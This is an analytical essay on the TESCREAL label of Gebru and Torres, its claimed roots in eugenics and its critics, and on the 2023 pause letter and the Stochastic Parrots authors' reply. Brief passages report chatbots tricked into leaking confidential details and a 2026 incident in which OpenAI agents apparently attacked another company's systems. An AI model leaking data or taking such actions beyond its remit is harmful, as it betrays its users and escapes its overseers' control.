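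The case for prioritizing AI risk can therefore stand without longtermism, but it then depends much more on guesses. A strong longtermist can be wrong about the risk by a factor of a thousand and still put AI first. Someone who counts only living people has to believe that the risk is fairly high, that money reduces it, and that the catastrophe would come soon, because most people alive in 2021 will have died of other causes by 2100. Forecasts in 2021 still put the danger far off, so the case relied heavily on longtermism. As forecasts shortened, more people could reach the same conclusion out of ordinary concern for themselves and their children. To object to them, Gebru would have to show that the danger isn't real or isn't near, which would take evidence about AI systems, whatever she thought of effective altruists.

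## The TESCREAL label

Gebru's WIRED essay blamed effective altruism for the race to build AGI, but few people thought of Elon Musk or Peter Thiel, two of OpenAI's first backers, as effective altruists. Within a few months, she and Torres had a word that covered both men and the effective altruists. TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one "bundle" of ideologies, which they argue explains why companies are trying to build AGI.

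### A name before a paper

Gebru gave a talk on the argument in early 2023, and in March Torres announced on Twitter that a paper was under review. In June Torres explained the word to a general audience in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The online journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024, after people had been arguing about the label for more than a year without being able to check the full case for it.

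Torres claims to have coined the acronym, though DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits Torres and Gebru jointly. The two were writing about the influence of a few ideologies on AI research and, Torres says, kept having to repeat the same long words. At a Truthdig event in July 2023, Torres illustrated the problem by describing Bostrom as a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a "singularity", worked closely with the leading modern cosmist, had ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Gebru said she had wanted to write about eugenics and AGI, and that these lists made it "kind of impossible to get to the point".

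Gebru and Torres claim that the seven ideologies abbreviated as TESCREAL belong together and drive the race to AGI. That claim needs evidence, though the abbreviation itself needs no defense.

### The seven parts

Most of the dates and names below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website that explains the 2024 paper to general readers. The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared. "Rationalism" here means the community around the website LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes.

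| Part | Central idea | When it took shape | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to redesign themselves, for example to live much longer or think better | Julian Huxley's essay of 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s | Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, and free markets are the way to get there | Extropy Institute, 1988 | Max More, Tom Morrow |
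| Singularitarianism | AI will start improving itself, and change will become too fast for people to understand | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller from 2005 | Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and powerful AI is among the most important things to reason about | LessWrong, 2009 | Yudkowsky |
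| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom's estimates of future people, 2003; the word itself, 2017 | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves |

The list is a little padded. Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, and accepts that Extropianism is mostly defunct. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that he had never met a cosmist, although the label grouped him with them. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, called cosmism a near-synonym for Extropianism.

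### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics is the project of improving humanity by controlling heredity. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First-wave eugenicists tried to influence who had children. California, for example, sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a model. Second-wave eugenicists hoped that genetic engineering and similar technologies would improve people within one generation.

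Gebru and Torres connect eugenics to the TESCREAL bundle through Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" by taking control of heredity. Gebru and Torres then trace the other six ideologies back to transhumanism.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are right that Julian Huxley, who popularized the term "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, but that doesn't make transhumanism false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which statisticians now use to find racial bias in software. A view's origins matter if the old idea still plays a part in it, so each view grouped under the TESCREAL label needs a separate check.

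Of the ideologies grouped under TESCREAL, transhumanism is the most open to the charge of eugenics. Torres calls it "liberal eugenics", in which individuals choose their own improvements without state coercion. Whether this is damning depends on what was wrong with the older kind. If it was forced sterilisation, somebody who wants a brain implant isn't repeating it. But eugenicists also believed that some kinds of people were better than others and that there should be more of them. Transhumanists may come close to this because they have to decide which changes count as improvements. Torres also thinks a voluntary programme would end up restricting freedom, which could happen if employers came to expect enhanced workers.

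Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a more specific example, a worry from first-wave eugenics. He wrote that less intellectually able people seemed in some places to be having more children, and that over a long period humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". His argument about AI does not depend on this claim, because a machine that resists people who try to switch it off would be dangerous whatever its makers thought about heredity.

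### Bostrom's email and the evidence of prejudice

Gebru and Torres also claim that the attitudes of first-wave eugenics are pervasive in the bundle today. Their best-known evidence is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. It included the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and a racial slur. Torres found the email, and it became public in January 2023. Bostrom apologised and wrote that the email did not represent his views, then or now, but he left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying he was no expert. Torres objected that he had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence.

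According to Globaia, other leading figures on the list also ranked races by intelligence in 1996, and some members worried that journalists would call the movement racist or neo-Nazi. This is good evidence about the Extropians of the 1990s, and Bostrom later founded an influential institute.

Evidence about the later movements is more mixed. Torres says that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and race. Cremer, the co-author of *Democratising Risk*, described a scoring system that leaders of effective altruism had tested on members of the community. It gave no points for an IQ below 120 and deducted points for an average IQ of 100. The system shows an unattractive obsession with IQ, but it ranks individuals, and many people who care too much about IQ reject any theory about race.

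Gebru and Torres have shown that several influential people said or wrote disturbing things, but not how common racist views are in the bundle. Torres told the July 2023 audience that once you start looking for such views, "they show up everywhere". But anyone who searches decades of writing by a large group, such as physicians or economists, will find some offensive remarks. To show that prejudice is pervasive, Gebru and Torres would have to compare the bundle with a similar group outside it.

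### From transhumanism to AGI

Gebru told the same audience that she had expected an indirect connection between eugenics and AGI but found a direct one. Her main example was the first book on AGI, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin in 2007. Goertzel wanted to build "transhuman AGI" and later wrote the cosmist manifesto in the table. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. Some contributors to the book noted that general intelligence was an unpopular subject because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*.

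Transhumanists did popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", but the goal is older than their movement. The 1955 proposal that gave AI its name already aimed at machines that could perform the most advanced human thinking, two years before Julian Huxley's essay "Transhumanism". Gebru also said that Goertzel "wasn't super influential" in her part of the field. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence, similarly objected that the TESCREAL account was "highly polemical" and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the objection about the other strands.

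The bundle does help explain why DeepMind and OpenAI exist. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on self-improving AI. Jaan Tallinn also invested. Musk, who funded both labs, said that MacAskill's book on longtermism was "a close match for my philosophy". When the labs were founded, in 2010 and 2015, there was little prospect of profit from building AGI, so ideas probably mattered a good deal to the labs' funders.

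Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but calls the TESCREAL ideologies "no less integral" to the race. That is hard to establish for recent years, because the profit motive became much stronger after ChatGPT. Google had a commercial reason to compete once a rival's chatbot reached 100 million users in two months, whether or not its managers had heard of transhumanism.

### Who belongs to the bundle

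Gebru and Torres point out that the same people recur across the seven groups. Yudkowsky was an Extropian who founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000 and then LessWrong. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow into one another until the boundaries between them are unclear.

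Torres's June 2023 essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. The second definition can include people who reject much of the bundle. For example, a nurse who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to buy bednets because effective altruists persuaded her would be a TESCREAList, even if she dislikes the idea of living forever. Danyl McLauchlan, who writes about politics for Radio New Zealand, observed that effective altruists, who generally want to help the poor, were astonished to find themselves in a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

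Links between organisations raise the same problem. Globaia's list of where the bundle's money went includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's AI company. But the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. Anyone who reads only the list would conclude that an effective altruist foundation had funded one of the companies in the race.

In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-leaning think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, called the TESCREAL account a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argued that it groups together incompatible philosophies. Yudkowsky's career illustrates the point. Extropians held that markets should steer the future and that pessimism was a self-fulfilling prophecy. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down advanced AI development and thought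 that otherwise everyone would almost certainly die.

Calling the paper a conspiracy theory is unfair. Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI holds these views, and that some don't know how close their own views are. Their argument also doesn't depend on a secret plan, since most of their evidence comes from what people published under their own names.

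At the July event, Gebru and Torres came close to saying what all seven ideologies have in common. Gebru said that the "REAL" part doesn't have to be transhumanist, though longtermists seemed to her to be. She suggested that the common thread was utilitarianism, since everyone in the bundle was trying to maximise something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. So neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is common to every member.

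TESCREAL is useful as a name for a social circle and the ideas that were common in it. Historians use "Romantic" in the same way, for poets who disagreed about politics and religion. A reader can't infer from either label what a particular person believed, so TESCREAL becomes misleading when a writer uses it to attribute Bostrom's views to a programmer who works on reward hacking.

### Paradise, doom and the people who want AGI stopped

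Gebru and Torres see the promise of AGI and the fear of it as "two sides of the same coin". Kurzweil expects people to escape illness and their frail bodies, and Altman wrote that humanity would flourish to a degree nobody can fully picture. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the "default outcome" of a badly aligned AGI is doom, yet thought people should still build an aligned one. Torres compares this to a religion in which AGI will be a god if it goes well and a demon if it doesn't. Both the hope and the fear give people a reason to build AGI, since someone who fears a badly aligned one can argue that careful people should build it first.

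Several founders of AI companies have argued this way, and the label describes them well. Gebru noted that Musk warned of catastrophe whenever he didn't control the leading company. He gave this warning after Google bought DeepMind, and then helped found OpenAI. He gave it again in 2023, and then announced xAI.

The TESCREAL label is harder to apply to people who want everyone to stop building AGI. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build it with present methods, rather than that the right people should build it first. In 2023 he supported an international agreement with military strikes on data centres as the last resort. At the other extreme, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres puts both men in the TESCREAL community and says they mainly disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

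The label has some basis. When Yudkowsky, who opposes building AGI, was asked how many people could die to prevent it, he replied that enough should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan rejects most of Torres's argument but thinks that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss: human minds aren't special, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech is what a medieval peasant would notice first.

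The peasant can learn a lot from the term "liberal democracy", but not whether taxes will go up, because that depends on which party wins. Similarly, someone who knows only that Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both TESCREALists can't tell whether either would sign a ban on AGI. For anyone trying to prevent harm from AI companies, whether they would sign matters more than what they think about life in space.

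Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on this point. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force, and thinks Torres should be more honest about what a moratorium would involve.

The label is even harder to apply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work unrelated to the seven ideologies, and in May 2023 he wrote about how AI systems might go rogue. Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle and was prominently citing Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Two months later, at the Truthdig event, she said that he had not been in the bundle before and had changed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to make people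 like Bengio take superintelligence seriously.

Bengio's worry about extinction could mean that the ideology had spread to a prominent scientist, or that a scientist who didn't share it had looked at the new systems and become worried. The label can't distinguish these possibilities if anyone who worries about extinction and cites the best-known author on it counts as part of the bundle. Under that rule, no outsider could confirm the danger, because anyone who did would then be counted as an insider. Gebru would need other evidence that Bengio had adopted transhumanist or longtermist beliefs.

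### Safety language and systems with a defined job

Gebru and Torres conclude that companies use the word "safety" to avoid responsibility. In their account, a company that says it is protecting humanity from a dangerous AGI can call itself an AI safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that companies use the phrase "benefiting humanity" for the same purpose. Gebru's example was OpenAI, which announced a large team to work on aligning superintelligence around the time of reports about the Kenyan workers who had filtered abusive text for it. According to Globaia, some of them earned as little as $1.32 an hour, and they said the work had scarred them.

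The contrast is ugly, and it is a good reason not to treat a company's talk of safety as evidence that it behaves well. But it doesn't show that the talk helped OpenAI escape any consequence. To show that, Gebru and Torres would need an example of a regulator, court or newspaper dropping a complaint because the company seemed to be guarding against something worse.

They have a stronger argument about testing. In the paper's abstract, they write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but can't properly test an undefined one for safety. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it will carry, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and nobody can write a list of tests for that. They give the example of Galactica, a 2022 model that Meta advertised for tasks including summarising papers and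 solving mathematical problems. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, for instance about crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

Gebru and Torres recommend "well-scoped" systems, meaning systems with a defined job. This makes harm easier to find, but someone still has to look for it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial analysis programs in *Gender Shades*.

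The claim that general systems can't be tested is a little too strong. A hospital can test a chatbot on the kind of summaries it needs, and the developer can check whether the chatbot will help someone make a weapon. These tests can reveal dangers, but they can't show that the chatbot is safe in uses nobody thought of. That is a serious limitation for a system with millions of users, and many AI safety researchers worry about it too.

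The argument for building narrower systems doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Galactica would have been just as hard to test if Huxley had never written about transhumanism. Someone who thinks the whole TESCREAL history is wrong can still accept the argument, and so can Yudkowsky, who fears general systems most.

Gebru and Torres also have an economic reason for preferring narrow systems. The head of technology at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete. But large general models performed poorly in those languages. In an interview with the AI Now Institute ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Gebru argued that pursuing "one giant model" stifles other kinds of innovation and causes new problems in tasks that specialised systems used to handle.

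### Whether the bundle is dangerous

Torres extends the 2021 warning about atrocities from longtermism to the whole TESCREAL bundle, again using thought experiments for much of the evidence. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for some unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye. Effective altruists have argued that it may be right to take a job with an "evil" firm and give away the salary.

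Brennan replies in Asterisk that Torres seems to object to moral philosophy in general, since philosophers invent repugnant cases to test where their principles fail. Effective altruists are unusual because they sometimes act on the conclusions. Brennan concedes that this is the source of the danger, but finds little sign that anybody has acted on the worst ones. Most of the conduct Torres complains about, such as raising money, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, is common to every social movement. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, advises against harmful jobs.

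The obvious counterexample is Sam Bankman-Fried, who took a trading job to give money away and later committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that any large movement contains some people who do evil. That is true, but his case is slightly more awkward for effective altruism because it, unlike other movements, advised him to get rich in order to do good.

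Brennan admits that members do what they call "getting off the crazy train", which means following an argument through several surprising conclusions and stopping before it reaches something monstrous. Hardly anyone can give a principle for where to stop, and Brennan says people want to change the subject when somebody asks. So they rely on common sense, rather than the theory, to protect them. That is probably enough for most people, but Torres worries about the person with a great deal of money or power for whom it isn't.

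Brennan then accuses Torres of having a more radical utopia, because Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan points out that about half of all children used to die before age 15, and that premature babies now depend on the machines Torres would give up. This is a fair challenge to Torres but a weak one to Gebru, who told the Truthdig audience that she was a technologist who just wanted to get on with building things.

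### How the word spread

Journalists adopted the term almost at once. Dave Troy published a guide to it in The Washington Spectator on 1 May 2023, and the Financial Times discussed it nine days later, both before Torres's own explanation appeared. In Scientific American that December, the science fiction writer Charles Stross used it to accuse billionaires of trying to make real the novels they had read as boys. Time explained it in a profile of Gebru.

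Some of the people Torres had in mind found the label funny. For a while Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList" and an AI accelerationist. He was probably mocking his critics, but he did hold many of the views the label covers. In October 2023 he published a manifesto in which he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and two writers in Current Affairs called it a "perfect example" of TESCREAL thinking. Gebru and Torres considered adding a letter for effective accelerationism, the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, but decided against it. Torres argued that the accelerationists and the effective altruists imagine more or less the same future.

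As more people used the word, its meaning became looser. Neşe Devenot, who studies psychedelics, applied it to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as medicine. Gebru and Torres have applied it to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency because of his alliance with Musk. In that use, the word means something like the politics of rich men in technology and has little to do with the seven ideologies.

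Scholars have mostly kept closer to the label's original use. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics, and says that it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley after about 2015. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses the TESCREAL bundle to argue that the humanity AI safety is meant to save does not really include Black and marginalised people.

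*Whose Safety?* also cites Gebru and Torres for the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement, whereas the summaries by Jaiswal and DAIR present them as mainly asking what motivates the race to build AGI. The two subjects overlap, since Torres also says that longtermists pioneered AI safety as a field. But the motives of people who want to build AGI and of researchers who want to stop them need different explanations, even if both groups have read Bostrom.

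### One side instead of two

In 2016 Crawford complained that people who worried about superintelligence were looking at the wrong danger. The TESCREAL label is a harsher criticism because it places them in the same movement as the people causing the danger. It puts the companies building AGI, the philosophers warning about it and the campaigners asking for a pause on one side, and AI ethics researchers on the other.

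The TESCREAL label appealed to people in AI ethics because it offered an explanation, other than hypocrisy or madness, for why Altman said that AI could kill everyone and went on building it. It suggested that he believed in a future so good that it was worth the risk. The label also fitted Gebru's experience. She said that effective altruists had once been a fringe group she could avoid, but that by 2023 they were at the forefront of the field's funding and were "preventing me from doing my job".

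The TESCREAL label was baffling and insulting to a safety researcher who opposed the AI companies, because it tied a belief about computers to forced sterilisation and the researcher couldn't answer it by arguing about computers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that by the end of 2023 some people in AI ethics were claiming that all concerns about alignment were fundamentally rooted in eugenics, and that some thought this undermined the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. The claim about eugenics goes well beyond Gebru and Torres, who state that many people who work on AGI don't hold TESCREAL beliefs.

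The label also made it much harder to follow Stix and Maas's proposal to agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Torres's essay presents the reasons themselves as the problem, and it places even the Future of Life Institute, which was asking for a six-month pause, among the "moderate" members of the TESCREAL community. Anyone who accepted that description would hesitate to sign anything the institute wrote, including a request to slow down the companies that Gebru had been criticising since 2020.

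## The pause letter of March 2023 and the reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The pause letter became public at the end of March 2023, and Gebru and her co-authors criticised it in a joint statement within three days. The two short texts have more policies in common than their tone suggests.

### What the institute asked for

The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but DAIR (2023), which published the reply, put the letter's release on Tuesday 28 March. Both dates are probably right, the first most likely for the text and the second for the day the public saw it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute had been collecting signatures for weeks. The institute later explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. Fortune (2023) was reporting on the letter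 by 29 March.

The letter called for a public and verifiable pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the main developers could not agree on one quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would check that companies followed them. Other AI development could continue.

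The letter presents the dangers as questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation? It adds that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The letter does not mention bias or discrimination.

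The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a note cites twelve works in support. The list is alphabetical, so *Stochastic Parrots* comes first, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to the Mail & Guardian, Gebru tweeted, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper." Bender called the letter a "hot mess".

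Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That is a reasonable standard, but this citation fails it, because Bender and colleagues could endorse only the second half of the sentence. They had described serious risks, but from systems that they thought understood nothing, and one of those risks was that people would mistake the systems for intelligent ones.

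Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute also cited, had a similar complaint. She had argued that AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those risks worse. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the twelve, stood by the letter.

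### The reply

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major published their reply on 31 March. They began by supporting several of the letter's recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems" that help people tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed these in 2021.

They then wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust ChatGPT uncritically and make the software seem responsible for what its builders do. The charge about responsibility is only partly fair, because the institute did blame the laboratories. But it described them as "locked in an out-of-control race", as if they could not help it, while the reply described the race as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive". A company can be both greedy and afraid of its rivals, and a rule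 that binds all companies would help in either case. As for the hype, the phrase "human-competitive" now seems fairly accurate, given the Olympiad result two years later, although competing with people on a test doesn't require a mind.

The reply's broadest accusation was that the letter addressed none of the harms that AI systems were already causing. It named three:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
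- Synthetic media are spreading rapidly, which reproduces oppression and endangers the information people rely on.
- Power is concentrating in the hands of a few people, which makes inequality worse.

The accusation is right that the letter left out the people who label data and the artists whose pictures companies had used. One of the letter's signatories was Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which Gebru had singled out in WIRED for taking artists' work. The accusation is too strong about propaganda and concentrated power. Propaganda was the first danger in the letter, which also complained about the power of unelected tech leaders. However, the institute treated both mainly as things that might happen, while Gebru and her co-authors were writing about things that had happened.

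Gebru and her co-authors attributed this difference to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They described the institute as broadly aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. None of that is in the letter, and its argument for a pause doesn't depend on the interests of people not yet born. The description may fit some of the institute's founders, but it is weak evidence of what the signatories believed. The co-authors seem to have sensed this, since they wrote that they were not surprised by the letter but were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

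Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wanted regulation instead of a pause. They said companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers who had developed post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output.

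The reply's only footnote concerns eugenics. The institute had written that society had "hit pause" on other technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and its examples were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. Gebru and her co-authors objected that eugenics was a real and harmful practice that continues today, not a "potential" one. They were right to object to the word. The institute cited eugenics as something society had been right to stop, so the example isn't evidence of sympathy for it. But it is a bad precedent for a precautionary pause, because California's eugenic sterilisations went on for seventy years.

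### The two texts, policy by policy

| Policy | The letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training systems beyond GPT-4 | Stop for at least six months | No call for a pause |
| Synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking | Agrees, and wants people always to know when they are seeing it |
| Legal responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
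| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Agrees, but also rules out academics who depend on Silicon Valley money, and wants a say for the people affected |
| Regulators | New authorities for AI, which track very capable systems and large pools of computing power | Regulation that protects people's rights, with no new authority proposed |
| Openness | More transparent systems, with outside auditing and certification | Companies must disclose training data and model design |
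| Work | Well-resourced institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices; society should not have to "adapt" |
| Research | Public money for technical AI safety | Nothing |

The two texts make nearly the same demands on synthetic media, liability and keeping decisions away from company executives. Their demands on openness differ but would work well together, since an auditor who can see the training data will do a better job. A legislator could have put almost all of both texts' demands into one bill. They conflict most clearly over work. The institute wanted help for a society that AI was about to disrupt, while the Stochastic Parrots authors didn't accept that society had to put up with the disruption.

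The two sides disagreed less about the pause than it appears. Gebru and her co-authors objected to a debate in which "our only choice is how fast to run", but they did not argue that companies should go on training larger models.

### Other critics, and the institute's answers

Mitchell separately told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk had signed the letter, although Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said.

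Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most detailed criticism in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the institute that misinformation, the effect on jobs, and safety were three of the main risks, but thought it had chosen the speculative version of each.

They argued that getting people to read propaganda had always been harder than writing it, and that the more immediate problem was people relying on chatbots that make mistakes. CNET, a technology news site, had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They expected companies to gain power over workers rather than replace them all, citing the low-paid workers who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT. They also pointed out that users had already tricked nearly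 every released chatbot into leaking confidential details, and warned that personal assistants built on the same models could expose their owners' data or shut down other systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that a pause would not contain the technology, since a 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good reason not to rely on containment for long, but it is a weaker objection to the letter, which concerned only the next and largest systems. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to regulate each use of AI through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

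Kapoor and Narayanan's division between real and speculative harms has not held up perfectly. In August 2026 the institute's newsletter listed "a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI", after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked another company's systems. The incident was both a security failure of the general kind the two researchers were worried about and an early case of the danger they had called science fiction.

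The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on the same day as the Stochastic Parrots reply, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. This addresses Mitchell's first question in principle, but the institute named no threshold. On hype, it said it was assuming that AGI was possible and closer than many had expected, and that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it replied "Absolutely not" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour and environmental degradation. It said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against these harms.

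This list covers most of what the critics had found lacking in the letter. It was odd to leave it out of the letter, where it would have taken one sentence. It is hard to tell from a document published on 31 March whether the institute had cared about these harms all along or was reacting to criticism, but the institute's record on the AI Act suggests the concern was not new.

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute went further in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which raises discrimination on its first page of argument, next to misinformation. The institute recommended compulsory audits by independent third parties and gave the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group. It wanted governments to keep records of incidents such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person, which is close to the kind of failure that *Gender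 Shades* had made people look for. It also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. That is more specific than anything in the reply. But the institute still did not ask companies to publish their training data, and made no proposal about the people who label it.

### People who signed for other reasons

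Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost nobody had much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The report was coursework without peer review, and people who felt that the press had misrepresented their views may have been especially keen to answer.

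Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to get regulators' attention, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. When Struckman and Kupiec asked what worried them, they talked about misinformation, job losses, people becoming attached to chatbots, the power of a few companies, the environmental cost and what the two students call "AI colonialism". Many of these concerns resembled those in the reply.

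The list of prominent names in the institute's PDF of the letter is also mixed. It includes Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had argued with Cave in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns belong together. It also includes Danielle Allen, who ran Harvard's centre for ethics, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The institute said that its staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and that everyone else had first seen it when asked to sign. The signatures are therefore mainly evidence that many people were alarmed about something, because the wording reflects what a small group thought.

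### Whether there were two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas open *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* with this exchange and argue that the impression it left of two camps is false. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. In these stereotypes, Ethics is concerned with social harms and Alignment with extinction. Ethics also thinks recent progress in AI is mostly hype, while Alignment believes the hype.

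They reject this division partly because its names are misleading. Calling only extinction a matter of "safety" implies that a biased policing system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it picks out. "Ethics" is also misleading as a name for one side, since longtermism is itself a view about ethics. They also point out that many disagreements don't follow this division, such as whether developers should release their models openly, how much power companies should have, and whether anyone can steer the technology at all. Accelerationists, security professionals and open-source developers fit neither camp. The two groups also share a distrust of technology companies, support for many of the same regulations, and a fear that mistakes built into AI now will be hard to undo.

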